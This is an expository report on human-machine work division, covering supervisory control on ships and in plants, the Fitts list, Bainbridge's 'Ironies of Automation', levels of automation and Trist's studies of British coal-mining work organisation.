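# Lessons from automation failures at sea and in industry for systems that combine human and machine work

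## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation moves work from people to machines, but it seldom takes over a whole job. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), an account of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, gives the example of an elevator with automatic doors and an attendant. Relays close the doors after each stop, and the attendant presses a button to stop and reopen them when he sees a passenger about to step in. His part in closing the doors has shrunk to watching for one event and reacting to it. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how well people and equipment suit each other, have studied such jobs extensively on ships and in power stations and factories, where the event is much harder to see than a passenger in a doorway.

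Definitions of automation differ on whether a person can still have part of the work. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, reserves the word for a device that independently performs a function that a person used to perform. A textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, also called *Automation*, quotes a looser definition, under which the device may perform all or part of a function that a person could conceivably have performed. The looser definition fits the elevator better. It also fits almost every system in which automation has gone badly wrong, because in those systems a person still had part of the work to do.

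In supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense of the term, the computer must close a control loop, which means that it measures the state of the process through its own sensors, compares the reading with the target, acts, and measures again. Their broader sense includes a computer that only condenses data into a display, or that turns an operator's command into detailed movements with no immediate feedback. The two kinds of system can look identical to the operator, who sees and acts through the computer either way and so may not know whether the machine is correcting its own errors.

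The supervisor works in a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene where necessary, and learn from what happened. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only over long ones. In a short essay of his own, Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, adds the "diagnosing of problems" between monitoring and intervening (Sheridan, in *Automation*). Diagnosis deserves to be a separate step because it takes time and tends to be needed when there is little time to spare.

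In a takeover, a person must assume control from a machine, usually because something is wrong. Most routine events are easy to design for, since either the machine or a person with any of various controls can handle them. Emergencies are rare, and each is different. Sheridan and Hennessy listed backing up a failed machine among the main roles of people in these systems. They saw the greatest potential for decision errors in this role, where the person is the last resort and much about the situation is uncertain.

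A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must approve, correct or be able to stop what a machine does. The phrase describes a rule about authority, whereas supervisory control describes a kind of work, and one can exist without much of the other. An elevator attendant who has the control button but is facing the wrong way is formally in the loop but isn't supervising the elevator. The phrase also covers very different amounts of involvement, from approving every action to having a stop button across the room. According to *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without a human in the loop because radio signals would take too long for the ground to deal with an urgent fault. By contrast, NASA worried about the consequences of failure with the early Mars rovers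 and had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them, though the rovers could have done more unaided.

### Why people remain, and what that asks of a design

Most elevators no longer have attendants, but they still have a door-open button for passengers and still need a mechanic. Larger systems keep more people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) takes as a starting point the observation by Bibby and colleagues (1975) that even electric power networks need human beings for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement".

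After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania, investigators found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing the operators. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that shares Bainbridge's title, the retired accident investigator Barry Strauch argues that this could not work. Any system can fail, he says, and somebody has to deal with the flaws its designers did not foresee. Bradshaw and colleagues make a similar point with a thermostat, which can do its small task without help but would fail if installed outdoors in Antarctica.

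Sheridan goes further and writes that automation has not replaced people "and never will". That is a sweeping forecast, and Bradshaw and colleagues grant that minimising human involvement can make sense in some manufacturing jobs. For this report, it is enough that people have usually stayed where failures are costly and conditions vary. The designer then shapes their job, whether or not anyone gives it much thought.

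So the design question is how the two kinds of work fit together. This is hard because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) stress in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Bradshaw and colleagues add that automating a subtask creates new dependence between the person and the machine. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, for example, an electronic trigger shuts the reactor down and injects coolant in an extreme fault. The operators must take the follow-up actions, and they manage the less threatening failures entirely themselves. To do their part, they have to know what the safeguards have already done, which nobody needed to know when one crew did everything by hand.

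Sheridan and Hennessy listed requirements for a system that a person could supervise competently. It should present all the information relevant to a decision and nothing else, in the most understandable form. It should alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least show the consequences of each. They offered these as ideals, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. A display that shows only what matters for the current decision may leave out information the supervisor needs to handle a later fault.

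Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make a more basic objection to this way of talking. In *The ironies of human factors*, they trace the field's troubles to its view of people as components of a work system, a mechanical analogy they follow back to Newton and to La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* of 1747. The objection has some force against "human in the loop", which makes a person sound like a part in a circuit. Designers still need to write down who does what, but the warning is a useful reminder that such a document describes the work as somebody imagined it, which may not be the work people do.

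### Three workplaces

Sheridan and Hennessy divide supervisory control into steering vehicles, controlling continuous processes such as oil refining and power generation, and running robots and other machines that do discrete tasks. People do these three kinds of work in places such as a ship's bridge, a process control room and a factory floor, respectively.

At sea, officers take turns steering and navigating the ship from a room called the bridge, often for four hours at a time. The officer in charge during each turn is the watch officer, who stands in for the master (the captain). Under the international rules that AMSA's *Watchkeeping standards* reproduces for Australian shipping, the watch officer is "primarily responsible at all times" for safe navigation.

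In a process control room, operators look after a plant that they mostly cannot see. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at chosen values, or set points, and the operators adjust the set points and respond when something drifts. Older rooms displayed everything on walls of meters and gauges because nobody could know in advance what the crew would need. A National Research Council chapter from the National Academies Press describes how designers replaced those walls with computer screens that call up information on demand. The screens save space and reduce searching, but operators must know what information to call up.

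The factory floor differs from both in that people and machines often work on the same object in turn. A study from EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, follows the International Federation of Robotics in defining an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that can serve several purposes. Large robots work in cages that keep people away. The car industry has the most robots in the United States, Britain and much of Europe.

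### How a ship knows where it is

The cases from the sea depend on a few instruments. A gyrocompass finds true north using a spinning rotor and the earth's rotation rather than magnetism. A speed log measures the ship's speed, in most types relative to the water. Dead reckoning estimates the ship's present position by projecting the course and speed from these instruments forward from a known position.

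A ship that makes 14 knots (nautical miles per hour) on a steady course for ten hours should be 140 nautical miles further along. This calculation leaves out several sources of error. *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of the American navigators' handbook known as Bowditch, lists leeway (the sideways push of the wind), current, and the errors of helmsman and compass. An unnoticed one-knot current across the ship's course would put it 10 miles off its line after ten hours. A compass that is one degree out adds about 2.4 miles, since 140 × sin 1° ≈ 2.4. These errors grow with time, and a navigator cannot detect them from the calculation alone.

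The navigator corrects this with a position fix, which comes from something outside the ship, such as bearings on a lighthouse, the radar range of a headland, or signals from radio stations or satellites. Officers commonly plot a fix on the chart every hour. *Introduction to Marine Navigation*, another chapter of the handbook, recommends gathering information from a variety of sources and comparing the resulting position with the voyage plan and the dead-reckoning position. Dead reckoning also helps the navigator judge whether an electronic position is believable.

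The simplest ship autopilots hold a heading. More capable ones follow a track that an officer has programmed, correcting for wind and current. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes one of these, which took its heading from the gyrocompass, its speed from the log and its position from a satellite or radio receiver. When such an autopilot is engaged, the officer sets the track, watches, and steps in when needed, which is supervisory control in the strict sense.

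### What the evidence can show

Accident investigators can recover instrument readings, interview the crew and reconstruct events minute by minute, which lets them establish that a particular chain of events is possible. The work is slow. When Pew and colleagues studied failures in nuclear plants in 1981, they spent nearly 120 hours on the decisions in each event, even though they had reasonably complete accident reports. They had access to only four major events, which Sheridan and Hennessy thought far too few for general conclusions. Participants' recollections are also biased, so investigators need to check them against records of what the equipment did, and in many industries at that time those records were fragmentary.

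Field studies, which follow people through ordinary work, are the best way to learn what operators are trying to achieve, which shortcuts have become habits, and how company policy affects decisions. Their results are hard to compare because no two process plants have the same equipment, management and training.

Experiments give researchers control. A full-scale simulator can present a rare fault repeatedly and on demand, but subjects may behave differently because the fault is no longer rare. The operators' actions also affect each run, so no two runs are quite the same. A laboratory task can isolate a single cause, such as how long a person has to keep watch, but it leaves out most of the real job's context. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that college students could stand in for experienced operators in studies of decision making, and they did not think any organisation should base design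 recommendations on laboratory results alone.

Comparisons of plant productivity examine whether factories with more automation make more, or better, goods for the same labour and capital. Unlike accident files, they can include plants where automation succeeded. But managers choose how much to automate, and a well-run company may automate differently from a badly run one, so a gap in output between two plants may have little to do with automation. Sheridan and Hennessy advised using several methods on the same problem, and a finding supported in both the laboratory and the field deserves more trust than one supported in only one of them.

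Hindsight also affects how people read accident reports. On 7 August 2004 the small passenger vessel *True North* ran aground at night in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. The summary by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, records that the master was alone on the bridge while a satellite receiver and an electronic chart fed course changes to the autopilot. A reader who knows that the vessel ran aground takes "alone on the bridge" as the beginning of an explanation, but would pass over the same words in the log of a night when the ship reached its anchorage. Hindsight is also built into the vocabulary of error. Sheridan and Hennessy define a mistake as a case in which the operator's intention "is later considered inappropriate", a judgment made once the result is known. A careful investigator tries to work out what the crew could see and had reason to believe at each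 moment, but nobody can entirely set aside their knowledge of the outcome.

Accident reports alone also don't show how often automation fails. The NTSB investigates accidents and publishes other safety studies, but no agency writes up every crossing where an autopilot worked or an officer noticed and corrected a wrong position. The maker of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had sold 260 units worldwide, 200 of which were in service. One grounding among those ships is not enough to calculate a failure rate without the number of voyages and other failures.

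An invented example shows how accident reports alone can mislead. Suppose 100 ships sail for a year, 95 with an autopilot and five without, and ten run aground, nine with an autopilot and one without. The accident reports would show autopilots in 90 per cent of groundings. Yet about 9 per cent of the ships with autopilots grounded (9 of 95), against 20 per cent of the ships without (1 of 5). Calculating these rates requires the total number of ships with and without autopilots, which the reports don't include. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted designers to build data collection into these systems that captured operators' recoveries as well as their errors, partly to supply such missing numbers and partly because operators "should get credit for the recoveries".

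## Dividing work by ability, by cost or by what is left over

Function allocation means deciding which tasks people do and which machines do. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, from Idaho National Laboratory, holds that someone has to make this choice whenever complete automation is unnecessary or unachievable. Nearly every ship, plant and factory meets that condition.

Designers have divided work between people and machines in roughly three ways. They can compare abilities and give each task to whichever does it better. They can compare costs and automate a task when the machine is cheaper than the labour it saves. Or they can use leftover allocation, automating everything they know how to automate and giving people the rest, whether or not it makes a workable job. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized",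 according to Kitchen Soap (2013), an engineer's blog about running websites.

Suppose somebody has to open a drain valve once a year. Dividing work by ability favours a motor, because it turns the valve more smoothly than a hand does. Dividing it by cost probably favours the hand, because a motor would have to be bought, wired and maintained to save a few minutes a year. If people get only the work left over after automation, the motor is installed as long as one fits.

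Dividing work by cost easily turns into leftover allocation. A firm that automates every subsystem where automation saves money will leave its operators the work that was not worth automating. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accepted low cost as a good reason to automate only if people's performance in the whole system does not suffer, and they added that the best choice for each subsystem seldom adds up to the best choice for the whole. Bainbridge notes that people also keep some work because the product isn't valuable enough to justify automating it, and some because the public will not accept a dangerous system with nobody in it.

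### The 1951 list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is the well-known founding document for comparing human and machine abilities. The US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning new equipment for air traffic control, paid for the study to cover the human side of the work. Ten psychologists, including Chapanis, began full-scale work in June 1950 under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. They visited facilities and manufacturers over the summer, wrote a first draft in ten days of August, and revised it three times with comments from more than 25 outside experts. The report was meant to propose a long programme of research, and it gave only general answers about what people and machines each do better.

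Those answers are the eleven statements of the Fitts list, which engineers also call MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

| People appear better at | Machines of the day appear better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
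| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Highly complex operations, meaning many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The group does not seem to have treated the wording as exact. Their own summary has six items on each side, because it separates speed from power, and it lists "memory" where the chapter has judgment. They also limited the comparison to "present-day machines". Several entries are now outdated. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, acknowledge that not all eleven statements still hold, and note that computers already did better than people at chess and, under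 some conditions, at recognising faces.

Fitts and colleagues did not recommend using their list mechanically, as a procedure for breaking a system into functions, looking each one up and assigning it to a person or a machine. They described four possible roles for the human operator, ranging from monitoring fully automatic control to having primary control with the help of good displays and data processing. They urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when these broke down, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead and prevent dangerous mistakes. They also wanted human tasks to be active. Other people copied the two-column table, which had no room for this advice.

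### Jordan's objection

Nehemiah Jordan had worked on the American air defence system SAGE for the RAND Corporation, according to Process for Usability's *The State of Human-Centredness in AI and automation* (2021), a blog post that quotes him at length. In 1963 he argued that the trouble with the Fitts list was the act of comparing, although he thought the statements in all the existing versions were correct.

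Jordan reasoned that comparing people with machines requires common terms, and that those terms come from engineering. Once a designer has described what a person does in those terms, another engineer can in principle build a machine to do it, and the machine will usually do it better. So the more comparable a person is to a machine, the less anyone needs the person. Birmingham and Taylor had already written in a 1954 paper that, mathematically speaking, man "is best when doing least". Jordan replied that the least a man can do is nothing, so the designer should remove him. Jordan called that conclusion ridiculous and therefore rejected the premise that led to it.

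Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are the reverse, so a designer should ask how the two can do a task together. The task is then a set of activities that both share, rather than something to assign to one or the other. In the elevator with an attendant, for example, the relays move the doors and the attendant watches.

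He also wanted designers to consider whether the job was worth doing for the person who had it. He thought a satisfying job needs skill, meaning and real responsibility, which a comparison of abilities does not cover.

Fitts came to much the same paradox himself. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a man performed a function, they would have a model from which to build a machine that did it, so failure to build one merely showed their ignorance. He said he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious, because the list reserves for people the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as reasoning inductively from examples. That reply works only while machines lack those abilities. De Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since brought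 inductive reasoning to computers, and a literal reader of the list would take each ability that machines gain away from people.

Jordan was less convincing about what should come next. He expected the practical difficulties to be resolved "with relative ease" once designers thought in the right units. But engineers still have to specify which equipment performs which actions, and they cannot work that out just from the idea that people and machines are "complementary".

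### Bainbridge and the leftovers

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how process operators think while they control a plant. She first presented *Ironies of Automation* at a control engineering conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982, and *Automatica* published it the next year as a five-page "brief paper". She wanted to show engineers that automating an industrial process could add to the problems with human operators that they expected it to remove. She also suggested remedies, both for plants where the operator takes over in abnormal conditions and for newer arrangements in which person and computer share the decisions.

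Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. She began with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore tries to eliminate the operator. But designers are people too, and Bainbridge observed that their errors can be a major source of operating problems, though people who had collected data on this were reluctant to publish figures that were hard to interpret. The designer also leaves the operator every task that the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and may get little support in doing them because nobody designed them as a job.

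Automation leaves the operator with two kinds of work. One is checking that the automatic system is working properly, which people do poorly over long periods. The other is taking over, or calling somebody more experienced, when it isn't. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge concluded that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods later described the tasks left to people more fully, in a passage that Kitchen Soap reproduces. Some are too infrequent or too expensive to automate, and are often trivial, like loading a conveyor belt or sweeping the floor. Others are too complex, rare or irregular, and may include tasks the designers could not analyse or even imagine. The same operator can end up with both kinds. Hollnagel and Woods would accept the rule of mechanising everything only where someone could guarantee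 that the machinery would always work without sudden human help, and they doubted that such cases exist.

Leftover allocation is flawed because it assigns tasks by what technology can do and assumes only that people will manage the rest. The resulting work may happen to suit them, but a comparison of abilities at least requires the designer to consider whether it does. This is why Bainbridge criticised the list of human and machine abilities less severely than leftover allocation. Following Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, and William Rouse, she called the list "no longer sufficient" because it considers neither how person and computer work together nor how the operator stays skilled and motivated.

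Bainbridge's paper is a review and an argument, so its general claims rest on other people's experiments and on examples from plants. It does not compare plants that gave operators whatever was left over after automation with plants that divided the work differently. Its logic is still strong, because it depends only on two premises, that some tasks cannot easily be automated and that these tasks are harder than average.

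### Levels between manual and automatic

A list of abilities forces a choice between a person and a machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered something finer in 1978, in an MIT report on undersea teleoperators, which are vehicles and mechanical arms that somebody controls from a distance. Without a cable, commands usually reach such a vehicle as sound. Sound takes about two seconds to travel three kilometres through seawater, so an operator at that distance sees the result of each movement at least four seconds after ordering it. Some of the control has to be on board, and the question is how much. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels:

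1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
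7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only when its own rules call for a report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and reports only when its own rules call for a report.

The scale makes the phrase "human in the loop" more precise. A person who must approve each action is at level 5, and one who can only veto is at level 6, where silence counts as consent. The scale combines different measures, though. Levels 2 to 6 differ in who chooses and who acts, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed a related problem in 2000 by splitting the work into four stages, so that a system could be highly automated in gathering and analysing information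 but much less so in deciding and acting.

Levels of automation also suggested that the division could change during the work. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions when other tasks were waiting. The threshold was one waiting task if the operator was controlling by hand and three if an autopilot was on. One difficulty, which Enstrom and Rouse had already recognized, is that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment.

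Researchers hoped that a system's level of automation would predict how well people would perform with it. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and concluded that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that this is weak evidence about real control rooms. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning took out those four and added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator.

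The rank correlation between routine performance and the degree of automation (on a scale from −1 to +1) was about −0.8 in one of these five experiments, +1 in another and zero in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, operators' awareness of the plant's situation rose with automation, although the usual prediction is that it falls. Five experiments are not many, and because the method ranked conditions by statistical significance, a zero means only that the researchers detected no difference. Even so, the predictions are too unreliable to base a control room on. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict performance in simple settings, where students can learn the task in a few hours.

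More data may not settle how to divide work between people and machines. Fitts and colleagues made measuring the relative abilities of people and machines their first research objective. Thirty-four years later, the reviewer Price wrote that the methods still needed large quantities of data matched to each new design. He concluded, "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

Practitioners disagree about whether levels of automation are useful. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in strict levels, then dropped them after experience, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody said yes. But the engineering body SAE adopted six levels for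 driving automation, and David Kaber, whose defence of levels Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, cites this as evidence that they are useful. The SAE levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also act on a car's speed and steering. Levels seem more useful for describing who may do what than for predicting how people will cope.

### The substitution argument

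Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, criticize the whole practice of dividing work by lists and levels. Such methods rely on substitution, the assumption that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest of the job unchanged. This could be true only if people and computers had fixed strengths and weaknesses however the designer combined them, an idea Dekker and Woods call false. When a designer exploits a computer's strength, the people around it have to adapt their skills and routines, and they acquire new strengths and weaknesses that the designer often did not foresee.

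The important effects of automation are therefore changes in the kind of work people do. A list of who does what does not show these changes, because it gives the same remaining tasks before and after. For this reason, Dekker and Woods want designers to stop asking who does what and ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

Even in a small system, automating one task changes the tasks that remain. When relays take over closing the elevator doors, the attendant still has to watch, but he no longer controls the timing. People also change the division of work themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

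The experimental evidence fits the claim that automating part of a job changes the rest of it, though overall performance can still improve. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge reports, a system performed worse with a computer's help because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. But Ephrath and Young found that an autopilot improved overall control in a busy cockpit simulator, while manual control was better for a single simple loop.

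If automating part of a job changes the work that remains, an allocation on paper is incomplete, and the designer also has to think about what the new job will be like. But the designer cannot stop allocating, because somebody still has to decide whether a person or a controller closes a valve. Even a team of people who get along well has to settle who does what. Gavan Lintern made this argument on behalf of engineers, who he thought would not take seriously anyone who gave up a concrete interest in allocation. Sheridan added that nobody had yet worked out in usable terms what cooperation between people and machines means.

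### In defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou go further and defend the Fitts list itself. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made, and think it should not guide engineering decisions. They judge it by six criteria from the cognitive sciences. They find its assumptions plausible, its explanation consistent with what psychologists know, and its eleven statements easy to understand and very simple. They also think it describes existing systems well and applies across many kinds of work. Designers of aircraft, robots and cars have mostly automated routine and repetitive functions and left diagnosis, planning and judgment to people, as the list predicts. Theories of complementarity, by contrast, make no definite prediction about any particular function, so nobody can disprove them.

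That last criticism is fair, but the evidence for the list is weaker than it looks, because leftover allocation leads to the same pattern. A designer who automated whatever was easy to automate, without considering human abilities, would also leave people with diagnosis and judgment. The match between the list and existing systems therefore can't show that designers compared abilities, let alone that the resulting jobs suited anyone. A theory that only describes past choices is also of little help to practitioners making new ones, who used the list or a variant of it more than any other method, according to a 1997 review by Older and colleagues.

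De Winter and Dodou are more convincing when they defend the 1951 report as a whole, which they believe critics cite more often than read. Hollnagel and Dekker, for example, quote as Fitts's own view a remark that engineers have perfected machines but hardly tried to improve the worker. The remark comes from the foreword by the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, who was quoting a nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. Viteles went on to say that psychologists were moving away from fitting workers to equipment and towards the principle that "machines should be made for men".

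More recently, researchers have tended to recommend that designers compare several complete arrangements instead of assigning functions one at a time. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) draws on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocating functions is basically exploring trade-offs between alternatives. This approach includes much of what Dekker and Woods wanted, because designers consider the job each alternative would create, and they still reach a decision.

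### A worked example

In an invented example, operators at a plant step in 100 times a month. Of the problems they deal with, 98 are easy and take 5 minutes each, and two are hard and take 60 minutes each. The easy problems take 490 minutes a month and the hard ones 120, for a total of 610. The firm can buy a controller that handles all the easy problems.

| Arrangement | Easy problems | Hard problems | Watching | Total | Saving |
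|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators handle everything | 490 | 120 | 0 | 610 | – |
| Controller takes the easy ones, nothing else changes | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 490 |
| Hard ones take twice as long without practice | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 370 |
| Operators also watch the controller | 0 | 240 | 300 | 540 | 70 |

Under the substitution assumption, the controller removes 98 per cent of the interventions and 80 per cent of the time they take. If operators who no longer practise on easy problems need twice as long for the hard ones, the saving drops to 370 minutes a month. If they also spend 300 minutes a month, or about ten minutes a day, watching the controller, it drops to 70.

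In general, the saving in minutes is 490 − 120(*k* − 1) − *w*, where *k* is how many times longer a hard problem now takes and *w* is the time spent watching. With 300 minutes of watching, the saving disappears when *k* reaches about 2.6, or 155 minutes for each hard problem. The formula also leaves out the price of the controller and any damage done while a slower operator works out what has gone wrong.

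Comparing whole arrangements can turn up options that a function-by-function method would miss. Suppose the operators keep 20 of the easy problems, which take them 100 minutes, and this is enough practice to hold the hard ones at 60 minutes each. With the same 300 minutes of watching, the total is 520 minutes. That saves 90 minutes, slightly more than automating all 98 would. Evidence is needed on whether easy problems keep people ready for hard ones, and in some plants they won't.

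The firm can get the 490 minutes from its existing logs before it buys anything, but it can't get *k* or *w* that way because they depend on how people work once the controller is running. It would do well to try the controller on one unit first and time the operators there.

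## When nobody plans the division of labour: a coal mine and a ship's navigation team

Bainbridge objects to leftover allocation because nobody designs the job it leaves. If she is right, work should go badly wherever nobody plans how people's tasks fit together. Two well-known field studies that test this had different results. On mechanised coal faces in Britain after the Second World War, successive groups of miners made extra work for each other every day. On a US Navy ship that lost its gyrocompass while entering harbour, the navigation team successfully divided an unfamiliar calculation among themselves without anyone planning how.

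### One stage per shift

Before mechanisation, small groups of British miners did the whole job of getting coal from their own short stretch of the seam. Each miner had several skills, and the groups largely managed themselves. Conveyor belts then let dozens of men work one long face, a "longwall". The belt ran along the whole face, and the men had to move it forward each time they cleared the coal in front of it, so everybody's work had to keep in step.

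*Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised extract from Trist, Higgin and colleagues' 1963 book on mines in north-west Durham, describes two 80-yard coal faces on either side of a main tunnel. The work ran in a cycle of three shifts. On the first, cuttermen undercut the coal with electric machines, scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the face for explosives to break up the coal. On the second, fillers shovelled the coal on to the conveyor and propped the roof as they went. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel roof supports forward while stonemen enlarged the access tunnels.

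Each stage depended on the previous one being finished. If the fillers left coal on the face, the pullers had to shovel it away before they could start their own job. The pit raised coal only at fixed hours and not on the night shift, so the official who came on in the evening had little time to clear a backlog before the faces had to be ready for the next day.

Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published the first account of this system, a mainly descriptive one, in 1951. Trist was a founder of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups, and Bamforth was a former miner training there. They reported that men on different shifts blamed each other for bad work, looked after their own interests and took days off to relieve the strain. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that output in the newly nationalised industry was not rising in step with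 mechanisation, that absence averaged 20 per cent, and that many men were leaving for factory jobs. Those national figures can't show that the longwall system was to blame, because better jobs elsewhere would have drawn miners away in any case.

In the later Durham study, the 38 men on one conventional longwall belonged to 14 groups with separate pay. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof props would affect the pullers, who left old supports in the path of the cutting machine.

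Men also received extra pay for clearing up after another group, so they had little reason to complain, and the group that left the mess had little reason to take more care. Trist and colleagues called the result "made work". It took up 25 per cent of all time at the face, and unavoidable interruptions took up another 7 per cent. The pullers were worst off, spending 62 per cent of their time on something other than their main job.

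Men trusted and helped the members of their own group, but competed with the other groups for a share of the same budget. They kept this competition quiet because they needed to stand together against management.

Managers had specified each task closely, and settling the pay for one 13-week quarter involved 170 separate items, but the plan did not cover coordination between tasks. No group of miners was responsible for the whole cycle, so coordination fell to the officials, who spent their shifts bargaining over payments and sending men to whichever face was running late. Even so, the colliery's managers had recommended the seam to the researchers as "very normal and well established".

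### One team, one pay note

Some miners had found another way to work with the new machinery. Bamforth came across one example when he revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where better roof control had allowed shorter faces in the Haighmoor seam. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men, with their union's support, proposed how to staff it, drawing on practices from before mechanisation.

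In Durham the equivalent arrangement on a longwall was composite working. Every man had several skills, and the men moved between tasks and shifts on a rota they drew up themselves. A shift that finished its work went straight on to the next stage of the cycle. The team shared one pay note equally. Trist and colleagues compared a composite face with a conventional one in the same seam at a neighbouring pit, where the cutting technology was the same.

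| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

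The composite face ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut, the strip of coal that the team removed in each cycle. The conventional face lasted 12 weeks, and usually needed extra men to do so. Made work and interruptions took up a third of the time on the conventional face and almost none on the composite one. One of the three overmen (the officials in charge of each shift) became unnecessary, and several of the junior officials felt at first that their jobs had disappeared. The colliery manager said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Management and the union had negotiated for a year to agree on the new arrangement, and the talks nearly broke down.

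### How much the mining figures can bear

The composite face's raw output was about 50 per cent higher, but its seam was thicker, with 26 inches of coal against 21, and its haulage system caused fewer stoppages. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency. The composite face reached 95 per cent of its potential and the conventional face 78 per cent after an allowance for poor haulage, which makes the composite face's advantage about 22 per cent. Without that allowance, the conventional face reached only 67 per cent and the advantage is about 42 per cent. The true figure may lie between the two, because the conventional system caused some of its own haulage problems: managers kept taking maintenance workers away to rescue late faces. Both figures depend on the researchers' own estimates of potential.

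The comparison also covered only one face of each kind, and the researchers had picked the two extremes of what they had seen. They acknowledged that the better conventional faces would outperform the weaker composite ones, and reasonably claimed to have established the direction of the difference but perhaps not its size.

A harder problem is that several things changed together. The composite men had a different pay scheme, in which 42 per cent of possible earnings depended on output and nobody got extra for clearing up after someone else. They had also chosen their own teammates. The first comparison alone cannot rule out that the whole gain came from pay or from well-matched volunteers.

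The researchers' second comparison partly separates the effect of rotation from that of shared pay and responsibility. Two composite teams worked neighbouring faces in the same pit, with the same equipment and pay agreement. On the first face, the men mostly kept to one job and one place. On the second, they rotated widely. The rotating team got 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. This difference is small and, with only one team of each kind, could come from the people involved. Still, it suggests that rotation alone accounted for much less than the gap between the conventional and composite faces, and that shared pay and shared responsibility probably accounted for most of it.

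The two teams differed more clearly in how they coped when the seam got worse. As the load on each man rose, one-day absences doubled in the team that kept to fixed jobs but barely changed in the team that rotated. The rotating team also assigned men less freely, putting its most experienced men on the critical tasks and keeping substitutes away from bad roof.

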